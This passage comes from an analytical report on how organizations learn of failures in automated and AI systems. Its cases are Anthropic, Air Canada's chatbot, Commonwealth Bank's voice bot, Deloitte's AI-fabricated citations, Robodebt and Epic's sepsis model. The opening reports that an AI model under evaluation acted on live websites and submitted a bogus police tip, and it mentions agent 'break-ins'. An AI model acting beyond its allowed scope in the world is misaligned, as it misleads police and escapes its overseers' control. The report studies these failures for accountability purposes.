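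Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That appears to be right, but in Philadelphia the impact was minimal because of how the police department handled spam. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective, who could not have known that a company in another state had generated it by accident.

Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained they had heard nothing for months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. If it discovered the tip more than two months after July 18, it told the police within about three weeks. A stricter escalation rule like OpenAI's could have shortened only those last weeks. To avoid the earlier delay, someone would have had to review the model's activity on live websites within days of the test, or restrict beforehand what it could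 submit.

Anthropic suspended a whole category of access over cases that had done little harm, while OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after confirming a serious compromise. This contrast makes Anthropic look more cautious than is quite fair, because Anthropic decided in the fall, after OpenAI's experience and Anthropic's own four break-ins had shown what agents with internet access could do. OpenAI's staff had to decide in early July, before either company had disclosed anything of the kind.

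## Air Canada, Commonwealth Bank and Deloitte Australia: failures found by customers, staff and outsiders

Anthropic found the false police tip by searching its own records. Air Canada learned of its failure from a passenger who wanted a refund, Commonwealth Bank from call center staff, and Deloitte Australia from a university researcher. All three organizations already had information that would have exposed the mistake, but the people who needed it lacked it or didn't use it.

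### Two refund rules on one website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where Air Canada said it did not accept such requests after the trip.

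Moffatt booked flights in both directions at full price, applied for the lower fare on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline for months. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

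The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation (Rivers, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on that statement. Air Canada owed the duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In Rivers' view, a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

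The airline also said that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Amazon and Meta used a similar defense when they blamed engineers for not double-checking an AI tool's advice. This defense is even weaker against a customer, who can't know which part of a company's website is out of date.

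The decision is a limited guide to the law. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and neither side appears to have used a lawyer. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so a company that submitted clear terms might do better. Rivers did not say how much testing of a chatbot would count as reasonable care, or whether an airline could recover its losses from the chatbot's supplier.

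It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented the rule, as people often assume. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the answer, perhaps under an older policy, so the failure may have started as an ordinary mistake in maintaining a website.

The contradiction suggests that different people were responsible for the chatbot and the page, as Conway's law would predict. Somebody had linked the two, but apparently nobody had to compare their wording when either one changed. A single careless team could have made the same mistake, and Air Canada has not said who maintained either one. But the representative who recognized the error could only note it for an update, which also suggests that someone else was responsible for the chatbot.

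In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The representative's admission had come about three months after the chatbot's answer, and the order came a year after that. A representative with the authority to pay would have helped Moffatt more than quicker detection.

### Commonwealth Bank counted the wrong calls

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that these were half of 90 planned job losses. The bank had said the bot reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

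Staff told their union that calls were increasing. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank was "scrambling" to cope, offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, in August because the bank had repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes.

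The bank reversed the 45 cuts that month, apparently before the commission had ruled. A spokesperson quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* said the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and the roles were not redundant. The bank apologized and let the employees choose between staying, moving to another job at the bank and leaving. The Market Online reported that the bank was also reviewing its internal processes.

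Both sides' claims about the calls could be true. Suppose the bot takes 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have answered, but customers start making 3,000 more calls a week for unrelated reasons. Staff then answer 1,000 more calls a week than before, but would have answered 3,000 more without the bot. If the bot handles mostly simple questions, the remaining calls will also take longer on average.

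Managers can check whether the bot works by counting the calls it handles, but to decide how many staff they need, they have to know how many calls remain, how long those take and how long customers wait. The bank has not published its calculation, but its managers seem to have relied too much on the reduction in calls credited to the bot and too little on the work left for staff. Overtime and team leaders answering calls were good measures of that work, and the bank must have had records of both, since somebody had to approve the shifts. As in the manufacturing firms that McElheran and colleagues studied, head office could consider the technology a success while the people working alongside it struggled.

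The bank's figure looks too small to justify the cuts even if it was right. Dividing 2,000 weekly calls among 45 people gives about 44 each, or nine per working day. If each call takes ten minutes, that is about one day's work a week per person, so the bot would have replaced perhaps nine or ten people. The cuts may still have been justified if the calls were much longer, many of the jobs were part-time, or the bank expected other savings.

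The evidence from call centre staff also has weaknesses. They had a strong reason to say they were busy because their jobs were at risk, and neither side seems to have published call counts. The Market Online states as fact that calls rose, but the bank did not concede this in its statement to HRD. The bank may also have reversed its decision partly to end an embarrassing story. The reversal came in the same week as a government economic roundtable where, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, discussion had turned to AI regulation. Still, the bank conceded the most important point, that it needed the 45 roles.

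The heart surgery study predicts that junior people will often see trouble before an organization recognizes it, and the bank's staff did. But fear of speaking up does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Staff objected through their union, and the bank backed down only after the union had gone to a tribunal. Staff could also gather evidence only while they still worked there. If the bank had completed the cuts before anyone objected, customers waiting on hold would probably have been the next to notice.

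### Invented sources in an assurance report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had to check whether the system's code matched the law and government policy. It charged about A$440,000 and delivered its final report on July 4, 2025. The department published the report that month.

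Deloitte's proposal had covered AI risks and safeguards, and the department had agreed in advance to a ChatGPT-based tool, hosted on its own systems, for analyzing computer code. The known errors came from a different use. Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that, just before delivery, the project team had used AI for two "publishing related tasks". The team used it to shorten a summary of a court case, and to complete and format citations to match a style guide. Some of the resulting footnotes cited books and articles that do not exist.

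Both organizations had therefore examined the use of AI that seemed risky, but the failure came from what looked like a clerical task. Formatting a citation is harmless if the tool changes only punctuation and italics. But a language model asked to "complete" a citation can easily make up missing details, such as a plausible title.

The invented sources got past several checks before a reader noticed them.

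| Check | What it could have revealed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Project team's review | Footnotes that did not match the source list given to the AI tool | Caught some errors and missed others |
| Firm's oversight | That nobody had verified the citations | Deloitte later said it had not followed its review and oversight processes |
| Disclosure to the client | That AI had worked on the citations | The team did not follow the firm's policy |
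| Department's acceptance of the report | Sources that no library catalogue contains | The department paid the final instalment and published the report |
| Outside readers | Unfamiliar titles by familiar scholars | An academic alerted the media |

The academic was Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, according to Newsday (2025). The Australian Financial Review put questions to the department and Deloitte on August 22, seven weeks after the date of the report. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, forwarded the newspaper's query to Deloitte that afternoon. *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025) quotes the journalist as writing that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two works cited under her name did not exist. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages.

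Rudge had the advantage of knowing the field, but a junior employee with a library catalogue could have found in an afternoon that the invented books did not exist. Another error would have been harder to spot, because a reviewer would have had to read the cited article. Deloitte had cited a real article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney under a false title, and according to the journalist it used the article to support a recommendation about software design, although Carney was writing about the conditions attached to welfare payments.

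Deloitte was slow to disclose the role of AI. On September 2, it told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Rishniw disputed this six days later. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologized at once and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations, but "at no point" had they told the client that AI was the cause. Deloitte later conceded that it had not initially told the client about the AI, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review article.

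Deloitte's explanation of the failed review also changed. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies but had missed some errors. In October, in an apology signed by chief executive Joanne Gorton, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm needs a better review procedure if staff followed the existing one and still missed invented books, or a way to hold reports back until the review is complete if they skipped it.

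Deloitte repaid A$97,587, or 22 percent of the fee. Its chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report, which found more errors, including some in the summary of the court case. In the corrected version, Deloitte added a note on the agreed use of AI to analyze code. Its list of changes does not mention a similar note about the AI used on the citations, the use readers had reason to ask about.

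Deloitte maintained that none of the errors affected its findings. That may be true, since much of the work analyzed code rather than academic literature. But the department had hired Deloitte for independent assurance and was now relying on the firm's assessment of its own errors. Finance officials asked in October whether the people who had investigated the errors were independent of the project team.

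By December, the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and the department's secretary believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff. The Department of Finance had written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. It was also reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). These steps serve to punish one failure and find others like it, but neither the firm nor the government has described a new check that would stop an invented source before publication.

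### Disclosure did not prevent a repeat

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar failure in a health workforce report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost almost C$1.6 million (Fortune, 2025). A local news outlet found the false citations in November 2025. The province changed its contract templates ten days later (The Independent, *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*). *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that the outlet later obtained internal emails showing that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to its investigation, and that a watchdog said it could not investigate the firm's use of AI. By letting Deloitte help explain the failure, the province provided little check on its supplier.

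Deloitte's competitors have had the same trouble. According to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026), KPMG withdrew a report about AI agents after GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found fabricated material and mangled citations in it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described similar faults in several PwC reports. GPTZero benefits from publicity about fake citations, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists.

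Governments have mostly responded by requiring disclosure. Canada's federal procurement department now makes suppliers declare any use of AI in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*. Deloitte's next known failure suggests that disclosure is not enough. Western Australia paid the firm A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of a plan to merge three universities. Deloitte disclosed in the document that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarize information and proofread, but the document still contained invented references. Critics began to point these out in October 2026 after a post on Reddit (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

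Deloitte described these as minor errors, and the government told it to correct and reissue the document. Guardian Australia later found wrong sums in the appendix, when both the firm and the government already knew the document had problems. In one case, two costs that added up to A$659 million appeared as A$399 million. Nobody has established that AI caused the wrong sums, but checking the figures in a spreadsheet would have exposed them. The state asked for a quick refund. By late November it had suspended Deloitte from government work, according to a one-sentence news item, Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

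A client can use a disclosure to decide what to check, but it helps only if someone does the checking. Tech Newsday also reports that Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, thinks governments need to be more involved in the research itself. A cheaper first step would be to withhold the final payment until someone outside the project team has opened every cited source. That would catch invented books and probably most misused articles, but it would not catch an incorrect total.

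### What it costs to hear it from outside

The money was trivial for Air Canada, which spent a year contesting Moffatt's claim for C$880 and eventually paid less than that. Moffatt spent 15 months recovering part of the price of two flights. Commonwealth Bank's later offer could not undo the weeks the 45 employees had spent "not knowing if they would be able to pay bills", in the words of Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary.

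The refund was probably the smallest part of Deloitte's loss. Once an outsider had found invented sources in one report, the government had reason to doubt the others, and agencies had to spend time reconsidering work that may have been good. If an internal reviewer had found the same footnotes in June, correcting them would have taken a few hours. The department had not made the error, but its reputation also suffered because it had published the report under its own name.

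Failures like these appear in public records more often than failures that organizations catch themselves. A customer or a union may need a tribunal to get a remedy, and tribunals publish their decisions, as journalists and academics publish their findings. An employee who notices an invented footnote just deletes it, which leaves no public record. Deloitte's team did correct some of the AI tool's errors before delivery, but the public knows this only because an outsider found the rest and the government released the firm's letter under freedom of information law. The three cases therefore can't show that internal checks usually fail.

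Many failures that reach outsiders still never become public. Other passengers may have received the same answer from Air Canada's chatbot and given up when the airline refused to pay. Official records can miss failures too. Australia's finance minister regularly gives the Senate a list of consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, including any breaches of the supplier code of conduct. According to a Department of Finance briefing, the first three lists contained no breaches. Deloitte's contract would have been too small to appear on them.

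## Robodebt: warnings that reached officials and did not stop the program

Australia's Robodebt scheme used rule-based arithmetic rather than machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, often for money they did not owe. The case is useful here because much of its internal record is public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained over 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, so outsiders can trace a warning from one official to the next. They have little more than OpenAI's own account of the warnings inside that company.

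Iyer cites Robodebt as an example of a failure at the boundary between two systems, because automated debt collection treated an estimate as fact.

### The income-averaging error

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight (two weeks). Robodebt used income totals that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. It divided each total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

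Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights of work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
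| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

Averaging keeps the annual total correct but makes the person appear to have concealed A$13,000 of income while on benefits. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced it to zero (both figures are invented), the false debt is A$500 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500. The government could add a 10 percent penalty. Averaging works well for people who earn the same amount all year, but they don't usually need benefits.

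The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared these two sets of figures for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch led only to an investigation. According to the Royal Commission's overview, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required employers to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged income too, often when the recipient agreed that the result was accurate. Averaging was a latent condition that probably did limited harm as long as somebody investigated first.

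Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, with as little work by staff as possible. Recipients had to explain the mismatch online. The system averaged the annual total if they didn't reply or simply confirmed it. When the wholesaler dropped a review, its customers had to find more of the errors. Robodebt recipients also had to prove them, with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

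By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The department said that about 80 percent of its first letters had led to a debt, which critics called a 20 percent error rate. The true rate could have been much higher, because the 80 percent counted some mistaken debts as correct. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter, for example, could still end up with a debt.

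### From legal advice to Cabinet

Officials received warnings from at least nine directions before the government gave up averaging.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 to February 2015 | Averaging may conflict with the law | Officials in two departments, then ministers | Removed averaging from the written proposal |
| 2015 | Most people in a pilot do not respond | Managers at Human Services | Kept a written brief from the department's head |
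| Early 2016 to early 2017 | A compliance officer says reviews miss necessary information | Supervisors, then the department's head | Did not address the concerns |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Press and welfare groups describe false debts | Ministers and Human Services | Improved the online system and attacked critics |
| January to April 2017 | The Ombudsman asks whether averaging is lawful | Both departments | Gave misleading answers |
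| From March 2017 | Tribunal members reject averaged debts | Human Services | Corrected single cases and did not appeal |
| 2017 | A tax official asks the department to stop using tax data | Human Services | Refused |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Social Services | Left it as a draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General says averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government | Stopped relying on it in November |

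Human Services designed and ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and had more expertise in the law. In late 2014, Social Services' in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. A former Social Services director told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", SBS reported, though the written wording was more cautious. LSJ, which dates the advice to November, reports that there is no evidence anyone passed it to Human Services at the time.

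In 2014, Human Services' own analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet circulated. The figure does not show how large the differences were, but officials should have concluded from it that averaging could not replace a manual review.

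In January 2015, Social Services told Human Services that the plan would require a change in the law. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, sent these objections to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". The warning still reached ministers in a February brief, which said that the plan needed new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the brief on February 20.

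About a month later, a Cabinet committee approved a version that said no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found Withnell had intentionally misled two Social Services officials on February 27 by telling them the revised plan would not involve averaging. He then deleted the reference to averaging. The branch that had designed the scheme had a "profound ignorance of social security law", in the commission's words, and had not properly involved its own department's lawyers.

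The people who understood the plan worked in a different department from the people who understood the law, as in several of the AI cases. This division can't fully explain the failure, because Social Services had delivered its warning and an official at Human Services then hid the feature it was about.

In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of people did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget, so the full scheme was likely to average the incomes of most people it reviewed. Staff drafted a brief for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), but an email recorded Withnell's advice that the brief was "not progressing". The Royal Commission could not establish whether anyone told her the results in person.

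### Staff, the press and the Ombudsman

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, worried that the new process missed information needed to calculate a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her assistant director and director. In January 2017, Campbell assured all staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor wrote to her directly, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. She retired that July.

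By the definitions used for the other cases, the failure surfaced inside the department, with staff like Taylor. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes public servants who felt silenced, as we would expect from the heart surgery study. But Taylor spoke up at every level available to her, and her warnings did not stop the program.

The public began to notice after September 2016, when Human Services expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December, newspapers were running many stories about people with obviously wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about the debts from debt collectors. There was also a report of a young man's suicide. That month, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to Alan Tudge, the human services minister, and explained why averaging produced wrong results.

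Tudge responded by making the online system easier to use and requiring a manual step before staff could raise an averaged debt. The department also suspended averaging in some reviews from February to August 2017. These changes were improvements, but they did not fix the central problem, which was that the government still used averages as proof. Tudge's side also fought back in the media and used information about people who had complained, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

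The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The Department of Social Services obtained new in-house advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, though the advice cited no legislation or case law. The department gave the Ombudsman the new advice but not the old advice. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, later called the departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

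When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the plan to deal with the objections. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately captured the legal requirements, and ministers cited this for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The inquiry was worse than none because it relied on the departments for its facts and then gave their account the credibility of an independent finding.

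### Rulings that nobody appealed

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On March 8, 2017, the welfare law scholar Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions there explaining why these debts were unlawful. A government minister gave that date in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Human Services recalculated individual debts when the tribunal told it to, but kept averaging everyone else's income.

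The department should have either changed its method or appealed to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling could have settled the question. The two departments had agreed that Human Services would refer decisions with significant legal errors to Social Services. Human Services clearly thought Carney's decisions were wrong, but it referred no such case until mid-2018. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at its lower level, so few outsiders could see the pattern.

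The manager of the appeals branch, named as Bundy in The New Daily (2023), had not read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme. She told the Royal Commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her point about workload is fair, but the branch only needed a way to pick out rulings that affected thousands of other cases.

The tribunal was also divided on income averaging. The minister said 424 decisions went against it, while The Canberra Times reports that 114 others accepted it. An official who had seen only some of these decisions could honestly have thought the law was unsettled. The Royal Commission gave the 114 little weight because, unlike Carney's decisions, they did not consider the relevant law.

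Other warnings came from outside the welfare departments. In 2017 Tyson Fawcett, a director at the tax office, asked Human Services to "cease and desist" using tax data until it could give assurances about how it used the data, according to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022). Human Services insisted that the program continue. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft. The Royal Commission later recommended that departments finalize such drafts within three months or record why they had not.

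### Refunds and settlements

The government changed its position only after two recipients went to the Federal Court. In March 2019, government lawyers in the first case advised that averaging could not establish a debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. At the lawyers' suggestion, it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who confirmed in September that averaging was not enough to establish a debt.

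On November 19, 2019, five years after the first legal advice, the minister for government services announced that the government would stop raising debts on this basis alone. The second case was settled soon afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people. According to the Royal Commission, the government wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts in total. Iyer cites A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The government also settled a class action in November 2020. In a June 2021 judgment on that case, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

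The Royal Commission reported on July 7, 2023, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government accepted 56 of the commission's 57 recommendations, some only in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A further class action settlement in 2025 provided A$475 million. About 125,000 people will share it, receiving A$3,800 each on average, and the government is due to pay them before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

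### Who could have stopped it

By early 2017, staff and welfare groups had explained the flaw to people with the authority to stop the scheme. Good evidence supports the usual explanation that those people had budget and political reasons to continue. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained Robodebt, mostly from Robodebt itself. To make averaging lawful, it would have had to ask parliament to change retrospectively what people had been entitled to receive. According to the Royal Commission, the focus on savings meant that stopping was never an option. Tudge believed that Cabinet's decision bound him, but the commission said he could have investigated and taken his concerns to a more senior minister.

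The diagnosis fits 2015 less well. The Royal Commission thought that Morrison should have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared between February and March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and disagreed with that view in its March 2026 report. Morrison's portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget, and the Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Ministers relied on department heads to confirm that each proposal was sound.

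The anti-corruption commission also thought that if Morrison had asked, he would probably have been told that Social Services now better understood how the plan complied with the law, because two of its officials had changed their minds during March. As in NASA's launch reviews, everyone at the top depended on the same few people below. The commission thought that competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented approval of the plan as it stood. The missing legal check was therefore a failure of process as well as governance.

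Several people dispute their share of the blame. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) blamed officials for giving ministers wrong advice. The Royal Commission had rejected as untrue his evidence that averaging was an established practice, but the later investigation heard that officers had long used averaging as a last resort. This supports his evidence about the practice, but it does not support him on the scheme, which used averaging without an officer first searching for other evidence.

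Campbell told the Royal Commission that she "did not notice" the change to the proposal and that ministers had not pressured her, according to The New Daily's *Top bureaucrat Kathryn Campbell ‘did not notice’ major robodebt change* (2023). The Royal Commission concluded that she knew the document was misleading and stayed silent. The anti-corruption commission found that she, Morrison and two other officials had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found corrupt conduct only by Withnell and Wilson, and referred neither for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how officials had run the scheme.

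Some of the scheme's designers honestly believed averaging was lawful, and both commissions accepted this. Justice Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. After April 2017, ministers could also rely on the Ombudsman's report. Their departments had helped to mislead the Ombudsman, but that does not prove the ministers knew he had been misled.

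Budget pressure may have done most of its damage lower in the hierarchy. No official who gave evidence to the anti-corruption commission said that Morrison had told them he wanted to avoid new legislation. They had little need to be told, because he had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop" and everyone knew about the savings target. The commission named an unrealistic timetable and unreasonable pressure from a deputy secretary among the main causes of Withnell's conduct. Officials who expect bad news to be unwelcome can filter it out without being told to, and the person at the top can then truthfully deny having heard it.

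Many of the remedies are meant to help warnings reach senior officials and ministers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to proposals that go to Cabinet, telling senior officials about significant tribunal rulings, and giving front-line staff a better way to report problems. By February 2026, the government said it had implemented the recommendations on Cabinet legal advice and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Commissioner Holmes doubted that rules would be enough and wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the government of the day, "because culture is set from the top down".

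## Hospitals that predict sepsis with AI: the same task under different organization

Hundreds of hospitals use software to predict sepsis, and different hospitals send its warnings to different staff. Comparing them is closer to a controlled experiment than studying Robodebt, which nobody can rerun with its lawyers in a different department.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate also fit many other illnesses. A prediction tool reads each patient's electronic record, calculates a risk score and alerts someone when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more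 cases but produces more false alarms. Staff who get too many false alarms start to dismiss alerts in general, a problem called alert fatigue.

### A model that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on records from their hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to NHLBI, the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67 percent, even though it flagged 18 percent of all patients.

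These figures imply that the model flagged about 6,900 hospitalizations, of which 843, or 12 percent, involved sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

The researchers also measured discrimination, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

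Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

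A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults found that the model looked accurate partly because it scored patients after they had received tests or treatments for sepsis. By then, their doctors already suspected sepsis (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)), so a warning was of little use to them.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, arguing that a higher alert threshold would suit physicians and nurses (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make the model miss more than 67 percent of cases. A better objection is that Michigan was only one hospital. Other outside tests of the first version found discrimination from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*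 (2026). In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

### Why outside testing came so late

By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using the model. It was easy to get, because 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems already used Epic's records software. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hospitals probably considered that ample evidence. They also wanted the model because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

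The sepsis model faced few outside checks. It was proprietary, and the Michigan team wrote that nobody had published an independent test of it before theirs. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* adds that no central body requires a report when faulty AI causes a patient to miss appropriate care. Drugs go through a single gatekeeper, but hospitals often have to validate AI tools themselves (Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, 2026).

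The failure was also hard to recognize from a hospital ward. A nurse who checks a flagged patient and finds no sepsis sees only one false alarm, and a doctor who diagnoses a patient the model missed may never learn that the software gave no warning. Someone has to compare thousands of scores with patients' outcomes to see the pattern. The failure surfaced at Michigan, one of the tool's customers, about three years after the model's release. Michigan employed people who understood both statistics and sepsis, the kind of overlap in knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal recommended.

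Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The original used the same fixed formula at every hospital, while the new one learns from each hospital's past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version.

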